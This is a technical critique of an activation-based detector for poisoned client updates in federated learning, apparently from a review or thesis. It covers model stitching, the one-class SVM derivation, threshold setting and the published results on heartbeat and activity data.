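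Raza and colleagues base the method on two propositions. One is that networks with the same architecture have similar internal representations, and therefore similar activations for a given input, even if they were trained from different random starting points on different samples of similar data. Raza and colleagues take this from *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021).

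Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's internal activations. The experimenter takes the early layers of network $B$ and the late layers of network $A$, freezes both, and trains a small stitching layer $s$ between them. For an input $x$, the combined network computes

$$A_{\text{late}}\big(s(B_{\text{early}}(x))\big)$$

The experimenter searches the allowed stitching layers for the one that gives this network the lowest loss. The stitching penalty is that loss minus the loss of $A$ on its own. A penalty near zero means that $A$ works about as well with $B$'s early layers as with its own.

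The stitching layer has to be simple, or it could learn the task by itself. For convolutional networks, Bansal and colleagues used a 1×1 convolution, which makes each new channel a weighted sum of the old ones, with the same weights at every position. As a control, they stitched the early layers of an untrained network to a trained one. The penalty was high, especially when they replaced many layers, so the stitching layer was not learning the task by itself.

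Bansal and colleagues then trained pairs of image classifiers that differed only in their random starting points. In several architectures, stitching the two networks together at any layer raised the error by at most about 3 percentage points. Networks trained on separate sets of examples gave similar results. The researchers conjecture that this holds for almost all networks that standard training produces, given natural architectures and data. All their experiments used images, whereas Raza and colleagues work with heartbeat and motion-sensor data.

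Balogh and Jelasity (2024) later disputed, in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, how reliably a low stitching penalty indicates similarity. They tested whether, within a single network, stitching rates each layer as most similar to itself, as it should. They trained ten networks of each of two types on small photographs. When they trained the stitching layer to classify the photographs, as Bansal and colleagues had, stitching rated the right layer most similar in 64% of cases for ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, and 24% for a small vision transformer. They attribute this to the stitching layer producing activations that are unlike any the receiving network normally gets but still lead it to the right answer.

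Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, stitched together models trained on entirely different tasks and kinds of data, and even fed clustered random noise successfully into image classifiers. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, attribute such results to a limitation of stitching, which shows whether the second network can use the first network's activations but not whether both ignore the same differences between inputs. They therefore train the stitching layer on artificial inputs that the first network represents in almost the same way as real ones. Under this stricter test, networks trained to resist adversarial inputs looked less similar to ordinary networks than earlier studies had suggested.

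These criticisms mean that a successful stitch would be poor evidence that a client is honest, but the detector does not rely on one. Raza and colleagues describe the reference model as a way to check "stitching connectivity", but their procedure never trains a stitching layer, and the auditor receives the raw activations. The detector therefore avoids the problem of a stitching layer making unlike networks look alike. However, the low penalties that Bansal and colleagues measured depend on a trained layer, so they are not direct evidence for the detector's premise.

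Bansal and colleagues also compared networks without a stitching layer, using centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA measures whether two layers represent the same pairs of inputs as similar, regardless of the order of the channels. For networks that differed only in their starting points, CKA values were inconsistent across architectures and sometimes as low as 0. Comparing layers channel by channel is stricter than CKA because the order of the channels affects the result.

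### Where a network stores wrong labels

The other proposition is that when a network trains on noisy or poisoned data, the first half of its layers stay similar to those of a cleanly trained network. If so, poisoning should mainly affect the later layers, which would justify recording activations there.

Raza and colleagues cite *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) for the idea that lower layers learn simple patterns while higher layers learn details specific to the data. The paper's main finding, however, is about the order in which a network learns during training. When Arpit and colleagues replaced between 20% and 80% of the training labels with random ones, accuracy on new data peaked before the network had fitted its training set. The network first learned patterns that many examples shared, then memorised the wrong labels. Arpit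 and colleagues did not measure which layers stored those labels.

Clients in federated learning often train only briefly, so a client with some random labels may send its update before its network has memorised many of them. The update may then resemble an honest one. This is less likely with label swapping, because a consistent swap is a simple pattern, which networks tend to learn early.

The claim about the first half of the layers comes from Bansal and colleagues. They randomised 10%, 50% or 100% of the labels of a set of small photographs, trained a network on each version, and stitched its early layers to the later layers of a network trained on the correct labels. The first half of the layers worked as well as the clean network's own when 10% or 50% of the labels were random, but not when all of them were. Raza and colleagues therefore state the proposition too broadly, because it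 does not hold for a client that randomises every label. This does not hurt the detector, since such a client changes more of the network.

Other studies disagree about where memorisation happens. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues, 2021) concludes that it occurs mostly in deeper layers and barely affects early ones. Maini, Mozer and colleagues tested this view in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023), using networks trained on data with 10% wrong labels. They reset one layer at a time to its starting values and retrained it on only the correctly labelled examples, keeping the other layers fixed. For most layers, including the last few, the network still gave the memorised wrong labels for nearly all the mislabelled examples, so the information must have been available elsewhere in the network. They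 traced memorised examples to small groups of neurons, often about five, scattered over several layers.

A change in an early layer can still show up in the activations the detector records from the last convolutional layer, because those depend on all the layers before it. The small number of neurons is a bigger concern. The server runs the model only on clean reference inputs, not on the client's mislabelled examples, and the few neurons that matter for a few memorised examples may hardly affect the activations on other inputs.

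Half of the attacks that Raza and colleagues tested do not depend on this proposition. In sign flipping, for example, the client trains on correct data and then alters parameters throughout the network, so there are no wrong labels to affect the network.

### Two swapped channels

The order of the channels creates a separate difficulty. When the server flattens the activation maps, it puts each channel in a fixed place in the audit sample. In the heartbeat example, the first 45 activations always come from channel 1, the next 45 from channel 2, and so on. But the numbering of channels is arbitrary, because two networks can compute exactly the same function with their channels in a different order.

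Suppose the last convolutional layer has two filters, one that responds to a rise in the signal and one that responds to a fall. At one position in a certain heartbeat, the response to the rise is 4 and the response to the fall is 1. The next layer gives the rise a weight of 2 and the fall a weight of −1 to calculate the score for a class. An honest client has learned the same two filters with the same weights, but in the opposite order:

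| Model | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Weights | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 4 | 1 | 2, −1 | $2 \times 4 - 1 \times 1 = 7$ |
| Honest client | 1 | 4 | −1, 2 | $-1 \times 1 + 2 \times 4 = 7$ |

The two models give the same score for every input, but their activations for this one differ by a squared distance of $(4-1)^2 + (1-4)^2 = 18$. An attacker who keeps the reference model's filters and alters only the output weights would have activations of 4 and 1. Its audit sample would differ from the reference model's only in the probability, by a squared distance of at most 1. By this measure, the honest client looks much more abnormal than the attacker.

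The same holds for any number of channels. If $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the weights before and after the layer, $\sigma$ is a function that the network applies to each channel separately, and $P$ is a matrix that reorders the channels, then

$$W_2\, \sigma(W_1 x) = (W_2 P^{\top})\, \sigma(P W_1 x)$$

The two sides give the same output, but their activations are in a different order. A layer with 32 channels has $32!$ possible orders, or about $2.6 \times 10^{35}$.

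A stitching layer handles this easily. In the two-channel example, it can learn the weights

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

which swap the channels back and bring the penalty to zero. This is why low stitching penalties are compatible with very different raw activations. Bansal and colleagues make the point themselves when they explain why they need a stitching layer: connecting two networks directly fails even if the networks are identical apart from the order of their neurons.

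The server could try to correct the order before it consults the auditor. One option is direct matching, which Balogh and Jelasity recommend over training for accuracy. It fits the layer $T_\theta$ that brings one network's activations $f(x)$ as close as possible to the other's, $g(x)$:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\, \lVert T_\theta(f(x)) - g(x) \rVert$$

This version passed the test, matching each layer to itself in every case. But $T_\theta$ can also rescale and mix channels, so it could undo some of an attacker's changes. For example, if an attacker multiplied all the activations by ten, the fitted layer would divide them by ten.

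Allowing only changes of order would be safer. The server would reorder a client's channels to best fit the reference model's on the held-out data, without changing their values. Only the last convolutional layer would need this, since the audit sample includes no other layer's activations. Reordering might not be enough, though, because two separately trained networks may not have learned the same filters. One may use several channels for what the other does with one. Raza and colleagues' procedure includes neither kind of matching.

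### A shared starting point

Federated learning partly solves this problem because all clients begin a round with the same global model. If channel 1 of the global model responds to a rise in the signal, channel 1 of every client's copy does too when training begins. Training changes the filter in small steps, and nothing drives two channels to swap roles, so after a short period of honest training, channel 1 of every copy will probably still respond to a rise.

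FedAvg could not work well if honest clients regularly returned their channels in different orders, because it averages parameters by position. If the server averaged the two models in the table, both filters would become the same mixture of rise and fall and respond with 2.5. Both output weights would become 0.5, so the score would drop from 7 to 2.5.

Research on networks with a shared start supports the same conclusion. Bansal and colleagues cite a finding that if two copies of a network train together up to a certain point and then receive their examples in different orders, every model on the straight line between their final parameters has low loss. This includes the midpoint, which is the average of the two networks. However, the copies in that finding trained on the same data, while clients train on different data.

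This concerns the clients' alignment with one another, but the detector needs them to be aligned with the reference model. The preprint and the thesis state that the reference model has the same architecture as the global model, but not that it starts from the same parameters. The proposition about similar activations even specifies different random starting points, and in that case there is no reason to expect the channels to line up.

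The published results suggest the problem did not arise in the experiments, since the auditor labelled about as many audit samples abnormal for honest clients as for the reference model. The models may have shared a starting point, or the auditor may not have been very sensitive to the order of the channels. The code could show why, but Raza and colleagues say they will release it only after the paper is accepted by a journal or conference.

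An operator can avoid the uncertainty by giving the reference model the global model's initial parameters. In the third-party version, the server would have to send these parameters to the third party before training begins. The alignment may still fade, because after hundreds of rounds the global model has moved far from its initial parameters, while a reference model trained once has not changed. Raza and colleagues' experiments provide little evidence about this, because their global model reached its best accuracy after a single round.

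The server could instead build a new reference model in every round by training the current global model on the reference dataset, as if the server were another client. Raza and colleagues list building the reference model among the steps of a round, but they don't say that it starts from the global model. This approach requires extra training and creates a security risk. If an earlier poisoned update went undetected, the new reference model starts from a damaged global model, and the auditor may learn to treat some of the damage as normal.

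## The one-class support vector machine as auditor

Raza and colleagues use a one-class support vector machine (OC-SVM) as the auditor. It draws a boundary around the clean audit samples and labels anything outside the boundary abnormal.

### Why the auditor trains on clean samples only

A two-class classifier would also need poisoned examples. The server could produce some, for instance by flipping labels in the reference dataset and training a model on the result. But attackers may use an attack the server hasn't simulated. Suppose an activation lies between 4 and 6 in clean models, and the only simulated attack lowers it to about 1. A two-class classifier might put its boundary at 2.5 and accept everything above it, including an attack that raises the activation to 40. A one-class classifier trained only on the clean values would reject both 1 and 40.

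*One-class Classification* recommends one-class methods for problems where one class is rare or missing, as happens in medicine. Their drawback is that the boundary reflects how unusual a sample is rather than how harmful it is.

Simulated attacks can still help. *Support Vector Data Description* (Tax and Duin, 2004) presents a closely related method that can use negative examples to tighten the boundary. The server could also keep simulated attacks out of training and use them to check the auditor's settings.

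### The optimisation problem

Schölkopf, Platt and colleagues (2001) introduced the OC-SVM in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*. The method maps each training sample $x_i$ to a point $\phi(x_i)$ in a space that usually has many more dimensions. It then looks for a flat surface, a hyperplane, with most of these points on one side and the origin on the other, as far from the origin as possible. For $n$ training samples, the problem is

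$$\min_{w,\,\xi,\,\rho} \; \frac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 + \frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\xi_i - \rho$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad \langle w, \phi(x_i)\rangle \ge \rho - \xi_i, \qquad \xi_i \ge 0$$

The vector $w$ is perpendicular to the hyperplane, whose distance from the origin is $\rho/\lVert w \rVert$. The slack $\xi_i$ measures how far sample $i$ falls short of the hyperplane, and is zero for samples on the correct side. The operator chooses $\nu$, a number between 0 and 1. A small $\nu$ penalizes slack heavily, so nearly all the training samples fall inside the boundary.

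The standard way to solve this is to attach a multiplier $\alpha_i \ge 0$ to each of the first constraints and $\beta_i \ge 0$ to each of the second:

$$L = \frac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 + \frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_i \xi_i - \rho - \sum_i \alpha_i\big(\langle w, \phi(x_i)\rangle - \rho + \xi_i\big) - \sum_i \beta_i \xi_i$$

At the optimum, the derivatives with respect to $w$, $\xi_i$ and $\rho$ are zero, which gives

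$$w = \sum_i \alpha_i \phi(x_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{1}{\nu n} - \beta_i, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

Because $\beta_i$ cannot be negative, no $\alpha_i$ can exceed $1/(\nu n)$. Putting these results back into $L$ leaves a problem in the $\alpha_i$ alone:

$$\min_{\alpha} \; \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i \alpha_j\, k(x_i, x_j) \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le \alpha_i \le \frac{1}{\nu n}, \quad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

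Here $k(x, y) = \langle \phi(x), \phi(y)\rangle$ is the kernel. The mapping $\phi$ appears only inside it, so the computer can calculate $k$ directly and never needs $\phi$. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

$$k(x, y) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x - y \rVert^2}{s^2}\right)$$

which is 1 for identical samples and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width $s$ sets how quickly it falls.

To label a new audit sample $x$, the auditor computes

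$$f(x) = \operatorname{sgn}\!\left(\sum_i \alpha_i\, k(x_i, x) - \rho\right)$$

where $+1$ means normal and $-1$ abnormal. With a Gaussian kernel, the sum is a score for how similar $x$ is to the training samples. Only samples with $\alpha_i > 0$ contribute to it, and these are the support vectors. Any support vector whose $\alpha_i$ is below the cap lies exactly on the boundary, so its score gives the value of $\rho$.

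### What ν controls

The derivation implies that at most a fraction $\nu$ of the training samples lie outside the boundary. A sample outside has $\xi_i > 0$. Its $\beta_i$ must then be zero, because at the optimum a multiplier can be positive only if its constraint holds with equality. Its $\alpha_i$ is therefore at the cap, $1/(\nu n)$. Since the $\alpha_i$ sum to 1, at most $\nu n$ of the $n$ samples can be at the cap.

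The cap also sets a minimum number of support vectors. Because the $\alpha_i$ sum to 1 and none exceeds $1/(\nu n)$, at least $\nu n$ of them must be nonzero, and the samples with nonzero $\alpha_i$ are the support vectors. With 10,000 training samples and $\nu = 0.05$, at most 500 samples lie outside the boundary and at least 500 are support vectors. Schölkopf and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions on the data and the kernel, the fraction of samples outside the boundary and the fraction that are support vectors both approach $\nu$ as the number of samples grows. The auditor compares each new audit sample with every support vector, so $\nu$ also affects the amount of computation.

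This property holds only for the training samples. An honest client's audit samples come from a different network and from held-out inputs, so the share outside the boundary can be well above $\nu$. The classifier will usually label some samples abnormal even for a client whose model behaves exactly like the reference model, so the server compares the poisoned rate with a threshold above zero.

### A worked example in two dimensions

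Suppose each audit sample has only two numbers, and the five training samples are the four corners of a square, $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$, $(-1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and its centre, $(0,0)$. Let $s = 2$ and $\nu = 0.4$, so no $\alpha_i$ can exceed $1/(0.4 \times 5) = 0.5$.

The kernel is 0.368 for two neighbouring corners, 0.135 for opposite corners, and 0.607 for a corner and the centre. The centre is similar to every other sample, so giving it any weight would only increase the sum that the method minimises. Its $\alpha_i$ is therefore 0, and by symmetry each corner gets 0.25. The score of a corner, which equals $\rho$, is

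$$0.25 \times (1 + 0.368 + 0.368 + 0.135) = 0.468$$

| Sample | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| $(0, 0)$ | 0.607 | Normal |
| $(1, 0)$ | 0.533 | Normal |
| $(1, 1)$ | 0.468 | On the boundary |
| $(1.5, 0)$ | 0.447 | Abnormal |
| $(2, 0)$ | 0.344 | Abnormal |

Four of the five training samples are support vectors, well above the minimum of 40%, and none lies outside.

If a sixth training sample is added at $(7,7)$, perhaps from a faulty recording, its kernel with the others is practically zero. With $\nu = 0.5$ the cap is 0.333, and the faulty sample gets a weight of 0.319, just enough to put it on the boundary. The auditor would accept another sample at exactly $(7,7)$ but nothing around it. With $\nu = 0.6$ the cap drops to 0.278. The faulty sample's score is then also 0.278, below the new $\rho$ of 0.338, so it falls outside. The boundary around the other five samples is the same in both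 cases, so the faulty sample does not distort the normal region around them. But it took $\nu = 0.6$ to exclude one sample in six, so in a small training set $\nu$ can be far above the share of samples excluded.

### Support vector data description

Tax and Duin's method encloses the samples in a sphere instead of cutting them off from the origin. Chang, Lee and Lin write the problem as

$$\min_{R,\,a,\,\xi} \; R^2 + C\sum_i \xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \phi(x_i) - a \rVert^2 \le R^2 + \xi_i, \quad \xi_i \ge 0$$

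where $a$ is the centre of the sphere, $R$ its radius and $C$ the price of leaving a sample outside. In terms of multipliers, the problem becomes

$$\max_{\alpha} \; \sum_i \alpha_i\, k(x_i, x_i) - \sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j\, k(x_i, x_j) \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le \alpha_i \le C, \quad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

With a Gaussian kernel, $k(x_i, x_i)$ is always 1, so the first sum is 1 whatever the weights. Maximising the rest is the same as solving the OC-SVM problem with $C = 1/(\nu n)$. The squared distance of a new sample from the centre is

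$$1 - 2\sum_i \alpha_i\, k(x_i, x) + \sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j\, k(x_i, x_j)$$

and only the middle term depends on $x$. It contains the OC-SVM's score, so a high score means a short distance and the two methods give every sample the same label.

With a linear kernel, the plain inner product, an OC-SVM behaves differently from a sphere fitted around the clean samples. Many networks set negative activations to zero, so the activation part of an audit sample often has no negative numbers. A linear OC-SVM then accepts anything far enough from the origin. If the clean samples lie around $(1,1)$ and an attacker multiplies the activations by ten, the OC-SVM labels the result at $(10,10)$ normal because it is even further from the origin, while the sphere would exclude it.

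### Kernel width and feature scaling

In the example with five samples, reducing the width $s$ from 2 to 0.5 lowers the kernel value between a corner and the centre to 0.0003. All five samples become support vectors, and the normal region shrinks to the training samples. The point $(1,0)$, halfway between two clean corners, falls outside it, with a score of about 0.01 against a $\rho$ of about 0.2. A very large $s$ makes the boundary a plain circle through the corners. *One-class Classification* describes the same range, from a Parzen density estimate (a sum of small bumps, one on each training sample) at small $s$ to a simple sphere at large $s$.

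A suitable width also depends on how many numbers an audit sample contains. For the heartbeat network, it contains 1,621. If these all vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, the squared distance between two clean samples is about $2 \times 1{,}621 = 3{,}242$. With $s = 2$, the kernel between them is $e^{-810}$, which a computer rounds to zero, so the auditor would label almost every new sample abnormal, including those of honest clients. To keep the kernel at a useful value, $s^2$ must be of the same order as the typical squared distance. Real activations are correlated, so the exact numbers would differ, but the width still has to grow with the length of the sample.

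Small changes are also harder to detect in long samples. In the same example, the squared distance between clean samples has a standard deviation of about 114. An attack that shifts one number by five of its own standard deviations adds only about 25 to the squared distance, which is well within the ordinary variation.

The three parts of the audit sample also have different units, so without rescaling, one part can dominate the others. If the 180 input readings have a standard deviation of 10 and the 1,440 activations have one of 0.5, the inputs contribute about 36,000 to the squared distance between two samples and the activations about 720. The inputs then make up 98% of the distance. Because every client gets the same inputs, the auditor would mostly flag unusual heartbeats, and honest clients and subtle attackers would get nearly the same poisoned rate. The auditor would detect only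 attacks that change the activations drastically.

The usual remedy is to standardise each number by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This also makes it easier to detect the drop in the true class's probability from 0.95 to 0.03, which was too small to notice among raw activations. If that probability has a standard deviation of 0.05 on clean samples, the drop is 18.4 standard deviations and adds about 339 to the squared distance, about three times the ordinary variation of 114.

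An operator could go further and give the three parts equal weight by dividing each part's squared distance by the number of values in that part. The same drop would then outweigh everything else. But the auditor would become largely an accuracy test and might reject an honest client whose model does badly on a rare class.

Standardising can make an honest client look anomalous. Some filters hardly ever respond in the reference model, so their activations may have a standard deviation of only 0.001. If such a filter responds with 0.05 in an honest client's model, the standardised value is 50 and adds 2,500 to the squared distance. Setting a minimum standard deviation avoids this. The server also has to use the reference model's means and standard deviations for every client. If it standardised each client's audit samples separately, an attacker who multiplied all activations by ten would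 look normal.

### The settings Raza and colleagues used

Neither the preprint nor Raza's thesis gives the auditor's kernel, its width, $\nu$ or any rescaling. The thesis does give such details for a separate detector of abnormal heartbeats, which uses support vector data description with a Laplace kernel and chooses the kernel width by grid search with 30-fold cross-validation. The Laplace kernel depends on the distance rather than its square. There is no sign that the auditor uses the same settings.

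The published results imply a rough lower bound on $\nu$. For heartbeats, the auditor labelled 15% of the reference model's held-out audit samples abnormal, which differed by 10 points from the rate on the auditor's training samples. The training rate was therefore 5% or 25%. For activity recognition, the held-out rate was 20% with the same difference, so the training rate was 10% or 30%. The lower figures are more plausible, since a classifier usually fits its training samples better than new ones. The share of training samples outside the boundary cannot exceed $\nu$, so $\nu$ must have been at least about 0.05 for heartbeats and 0.10 for activity recognition.

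Judging by the results, a Gaussian or similar kernel is a better guess than a linear one. The auditor labelled every audit sample abnormal when the attacker set all parameters to one large constant. A linear OC-SVM would probably have accepted the huge positive activations that this attack tends to produce, unless the researchers had centred the data first.

Other researchers cannot reproduce the auditor without its settings, and it is unclear how Raza and colleagues chose them. If they tried several widths and kept the one that best detected their eight attacks, they tuned the auditor to those attacks, and the results would be weaker evidence that it can detect unknown ones.

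An operator has to choose settings without knowing the future attacks. It can set $\nu$ to the share of clean samples it will accept outside the boundary, and start with a kernel width near the median distance between clean samples. Tax and Duin (2001), in *Uniform Object Generation for Optimizing One-class Classifiers*, proposed testing such choices on artificial outliers scattered uniformly around the data. With 1,621 dimensions, however, almost all of these outliers would land far from the clean samples, where even a very loose boundary would exclude them. Simulated attacks are a harder test, especially if the operator leaves some kinds of attack out of the tuning and tries them only at the end.

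The auditor's training samples all come from one reference model, so they cover variation between inputs but not between honest networks. As a result, the boundary includes an honest client's model only if it differs from the reference model by no more than clean samples differ from one another. Training several reference models from the same starting point on different parts of the data, and pooling their audit samples, would add variation between honest networks.

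### One-class detectors that use weights or gradients

Other detectors learn what is normal from different features. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Abnormal Client Behavior Detection in Federated Learning*, used the weights of the client's model instead of its activations. The server picks 3,000 weights at random from the last convolutional layer and feeds them to an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. An autoencoder trained on normal weights rebuilds unusual weights less accurately than normal ones, so a large reconstruction error suggests that the client's model is abnormal.

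The server can reject clients with large errors or reduce their influence. To reduce their influence, it computes an anomaly score $A_k = (1 + Err_k)/(1 + Err_{\min})$ for each client and divides the client's usual weight in the average by $A_k^2$. If two clients with equal amounts of data have errors of 0.5 and 5, their scores are 1 and 4, and the second client's share drops from 50% to about 6%.

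This autoencoder learned from client updates that the server had accumulated earlier. Raza and colleagues object that enough benign updates are hard to get and that if some of the stored updates are poisoned, the autoencoder may learn to treat them as normal. The objection doesn't apply to the next design by the team that built this autoencoder. In *Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020) trained the model centrally on public data, collected its weights after every update step, and used these weights to train a variational autoencoder, which compresses each input to a probability distribution instead of a single point.

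In each round, the server rejects every client whose reconstruction error is above the average. Li and colleagues tested this with 100 clients per round on handwritten characters, digits and tweet sentiment. With 30 or 50 attackers who reversed the signs of their updates or added noise, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was between 0.97 and 1.00. With 20 or 30 attackers who planted backdoors, it was between 0.87 and 1.00. The clients had non-IID data, but the public data was the test portion of the same datasets, which is a closer match than most operators could expect.

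Attackers can manipulate a threshold set at the average error, although Li and colleagues argue that a threshold set only after all updates have arrived is hard to anticipate. If six honest clients have an error of 1, three attackers have an error of 8 and a fourth attacker sends an update with an error of 1,000, the average is 103. The server then rejects only the fourth attacker and accepts the other three. The rule also rejects every client with an above-average error in rounds without attackers, though Li and colleagues report that this reduced accuracy very little. The OC-SVM auditor avoids both problems because its boundary doesn't depend on what the other clients send.

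Carney, Dagher and colleagues (2025) designed *FIDELIS* to remove the trusted third party, which they consider unrealistic. Its clients share a public dataset that attackers cannot modify, and each client trains its own "judge" on it. The client first simulates several clients by repeatedly training the initial model on the public data, and records nine statistics of the gradients in each batch, such as their mean, range and skew. It then summarises each statistic across the batches with five numbers, giving 45 features per simulated client. These repeated runs are closer to the pooled reference models suggested above than to Raza and colleagues' single reference model.

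The detector is an isolation forest, which splits the data at random values of randomly chosen features until each sample is alone. The number of splits needed to isolate a sample is its path length. Unusual samples usually need fewer splits, so a short path marks a sample as an anomaly.

The clients vote for the judge that performs best on held-out public data, then use it to check every update and accept those that get more than half of the votes. The voting requires an honest majority, although the judge itself examines each update separately. Because the held-out data is all clean, a judge can pass by labelling everything normal. A malicious client could therefore submit a judge that accepts every update, and honest clients would vote for it.

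Carney and colleagues tested FIDELIS on photographs of cats and dogs, with a quarter of the clients labelling some of their dogs as cats. The judge detected 95% to 100% of the malicious updates for most of the training, but the F1 score was mostly between 70% and 75%. If that score refers to malicious updates, only about 54% to 62% of the rejected updates were malicious. At that rate, with 25 malicious clients out of 100, the judge would reject updates from roughly 15 to 21 honest clients per round. The global model's accuracy still stayed above 98% with up to 35% malicious clients. However, the task was easy, the network was pretrained, and clients drew many of their images from a shared pool, so losing honest updates did little harm.

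### A direct comparison of one-class methods

In *Temporal Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning*, Mapakshi, Akther and Stamp (2025) compared four detectors on the same features. Besides the OC-SVM and the isolation forest, they tested the local outlier factor, which identifies samples whose surroundings are sparser than their neighbours', and robust covariance, which fits a bell-shaped distribution to the data while limiting the effect of extreme samples.

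| Detector | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| OC-SVM | 97.0% |
| Isolation forest | 88.8% |
| Local outlier factor | 87.8% |
| Robust covariance | 81.9% |

A quarter of the clients were malicious, so a detector that accepted every client would score 75%. Robust covariance scored only about 7 points higher.

The OC-SVM's lead is little evidence of how well it audits activations. The features were each client's loss and its precision, recall and F1 score for each MNIST digit, a total of 31 numbers instead of more than a thousand. More importantly, Mapakshi and colleagues trained the detectors with labels marking clients as honest or malicious, chose each detector's settings by grid search, and then repeated the same experiments to measure accuracy. An operator facing unknown attacks has no such labels and may not find settings that work as well.

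Even with this advantage, the OC-SVM did not always help. When attackers poisoned the model throughout training, the OC-SVM raised a convolutional network's accuracy from 10% to 81%. But when attackers flipped labels only in the middle rounds, a recurrent network reached 91% without the OC-SVM and 84% with it. The attack had done little damage by itself, so the OC-SVM most likely lowered accuracy by rejecting too many honest clients.

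## The rejection threshold and the published tests

The auditor labels one audit sample at a time, but the server has to accept or reject a client's whole update. Raza and colleagues bridge the gap by counting. If client $i$'s model produces $z$ audit samples and the auditor labels $o$ of them abnormal, the client's poisoned rate is

$$h_i = \frac{100 \times o}{z}$$

A client with 750 abnormal samples out of 5,000 has a poisoned rate of 15%. The server includes the update in the average if $h_i \le P$ and discards it otherwise.

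### How the server sets the threshold

The threshold comes from the reference model alone:

$$P = h_{\text{test}} + \alpha\,\lvert h_{\text{test}} - h_{\text{train}}\rvert$$

Here $h_{\text{train}}$ is the reference model's poisoned rate on its training data, and $h_{\text{test}}$ is its rate on the held-out data. The operator can widen or narrow the margin with $\alpha$, which Raza and colleagues set to 1. For heartbeats, $h_{\text{test}}$ was 15% and the two rates differed by 10 percentage points, so $P = 15 + 10 = 25$. For activity recognition, $P = 20 + 10 = 30$.

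Starting from $h_{\text{test}}$ makes sense, because a model known to be clean produces this rate on the same inputs that the clients' models receive. The margin is harder to justify. It should allow for differences between honest clients and the reference model, but both rates come from the reference model, so the gap between them contains no information about other clients. The gap mostly measures how much worse the auditor fits new inputs than the ones it trained on.

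If the auditor fits both equally well, the margin is zero and $P$ equals $h_{\text{test}}$. An honest client that behaves just like the reference model then has a roughly even chance of being rejected. With no margin, the server in the published tests would have rejected honest updates in 3 of 16 cases for heartbeats and 9 of 16 for activity recognition.

A badly fitted auditor can instead make the server accept every client. Suppose the kernel is so narrow that the auditor labels 5% of the training samples abnormal but 60% of the held-out ones. The threshold is then $60 + 55 = 115$, which no client can exceed because a poisoned rate is at most 100.

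The rule therefore does not guarantee any particular false positive rate. An operator who wants such a guarantee could train 19 more clean models on different samples of the reference data, compute each one's poisoned rate and use the highest as the threshold. If an honest client's rate behaves like another draw from the same distribution, each of the 20 rates is equally likely to be the highest, so the chance of a false positive is at most 1 in 20. Non-IID client data would weaken this guarantee, but it would at least be based on measured variation between models.

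### The set-up of the tests

The heartbeat data came from an arrhythmia database with 109,446 heartbeats from 47 people. The activity data came from accelerometers, gyroscopes and magnetometers worn by people during activities such as jogging, eating and vacuuming. Raza and colleagues trained a convolutional network for each task and did not try to maximize its accuracy.

The published tests simulated two honest clients and one attacker, which switched to a different one of the eight attacks each round. The data was divided randomly but unevenly. In the heartbeat data, one honest client had 40% fewer normal beats than the other clients, and the second had 50% fewer beats of one abnormal type. The attacker had an equal number of examples of every class, which was meant to make its attacks stronger.

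The global model reached its best accuracy after one round, so each attack had a single round to do damage. The tables give one result per attack and client, with no repeated runs.

### Accuracy on individual audit samples

Before testing whole updates, Raza and colleagues checked how well the auditor sorts individual audit samples. They mixed samples from honest clients with samples from all eight attacks.

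| Task | Honest samples | Labelled normal | Malicious samples | Labelled abnormal | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeats | 9,000 | 97% | 9,000 | 100% | 99% |
| Activities | 22,280 | 95% | 11,140 | 91% | 94% |

They conclude from the overall accuracy that the server will catch every malicious update, since the poisoned rates would be around 99% and 94%. This doesn't follow, because overall accuracy includes the honest samples, while an attacker's poisoned rate depends only on the malicious ones. The accuracy on malicious samples is also an average over eight attacks. Seven attacks at 100% and one at 20% would average 90%, and the server would accept the one at 20% under either threshold.

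The sample-level results also fit poorly with the results for whole updates. In the heartbeat test above, the auditor labelled only 3% of honest samples abnormal. In the tests of whole updates, honest clients' poisoned rates were between 9.7% and 22.1%. The attackers' rates averaged 93% across the eight attacks, compared with 100% in the sample-level test. The client data was more evenly divided in the sample-level test, which may explain part of the difference, but this can't explain the reference model's rate of 15%, because that model never uses client data. The rates for whole updates are the better evidence, because the server's decisions depend on them.

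### Poisoned rates of attackers and honest clients

The table gives every poisoned rate that Raza and colleagues report, in percent. The threshold was 25 for heartbeats and 30 for activities.

| Attack | Heartbeats: attacker | Heartbeats: honest clients | Activities: attacker | Activities: honest clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random label flipping | 100 | 14.5 and 19.0 | 100 | 23.5 and 10.0 |
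| Label flipping with feature noise | 100 | 10.2 and 14.5 | 94.5 | 23.3 and 11.5 |
| Label swapping | 47.7 | 12.1 and 21.3 | 81.2 | 21.1 and 19.7 |
| Feature noise | 100 | 13.3 and 22.1 | 91.0 | 18.3 and 16.1 |
| Sign flipping | 100 | 10.0 and 11.7 | 100 | 20.3 and 19.5 |
| Same-value parameters | 100 | 10.2 and 10.1 | 100 | 20.2 and 20.1 |
| Added Gaussian noise | 96.1 | 9.9 and 9.7 | 90.1 | 20.1 and 19.7 |
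| Gradient ascent | 100 | 10.1 and 10.4 | 100 | 20.3 and 20.1 |

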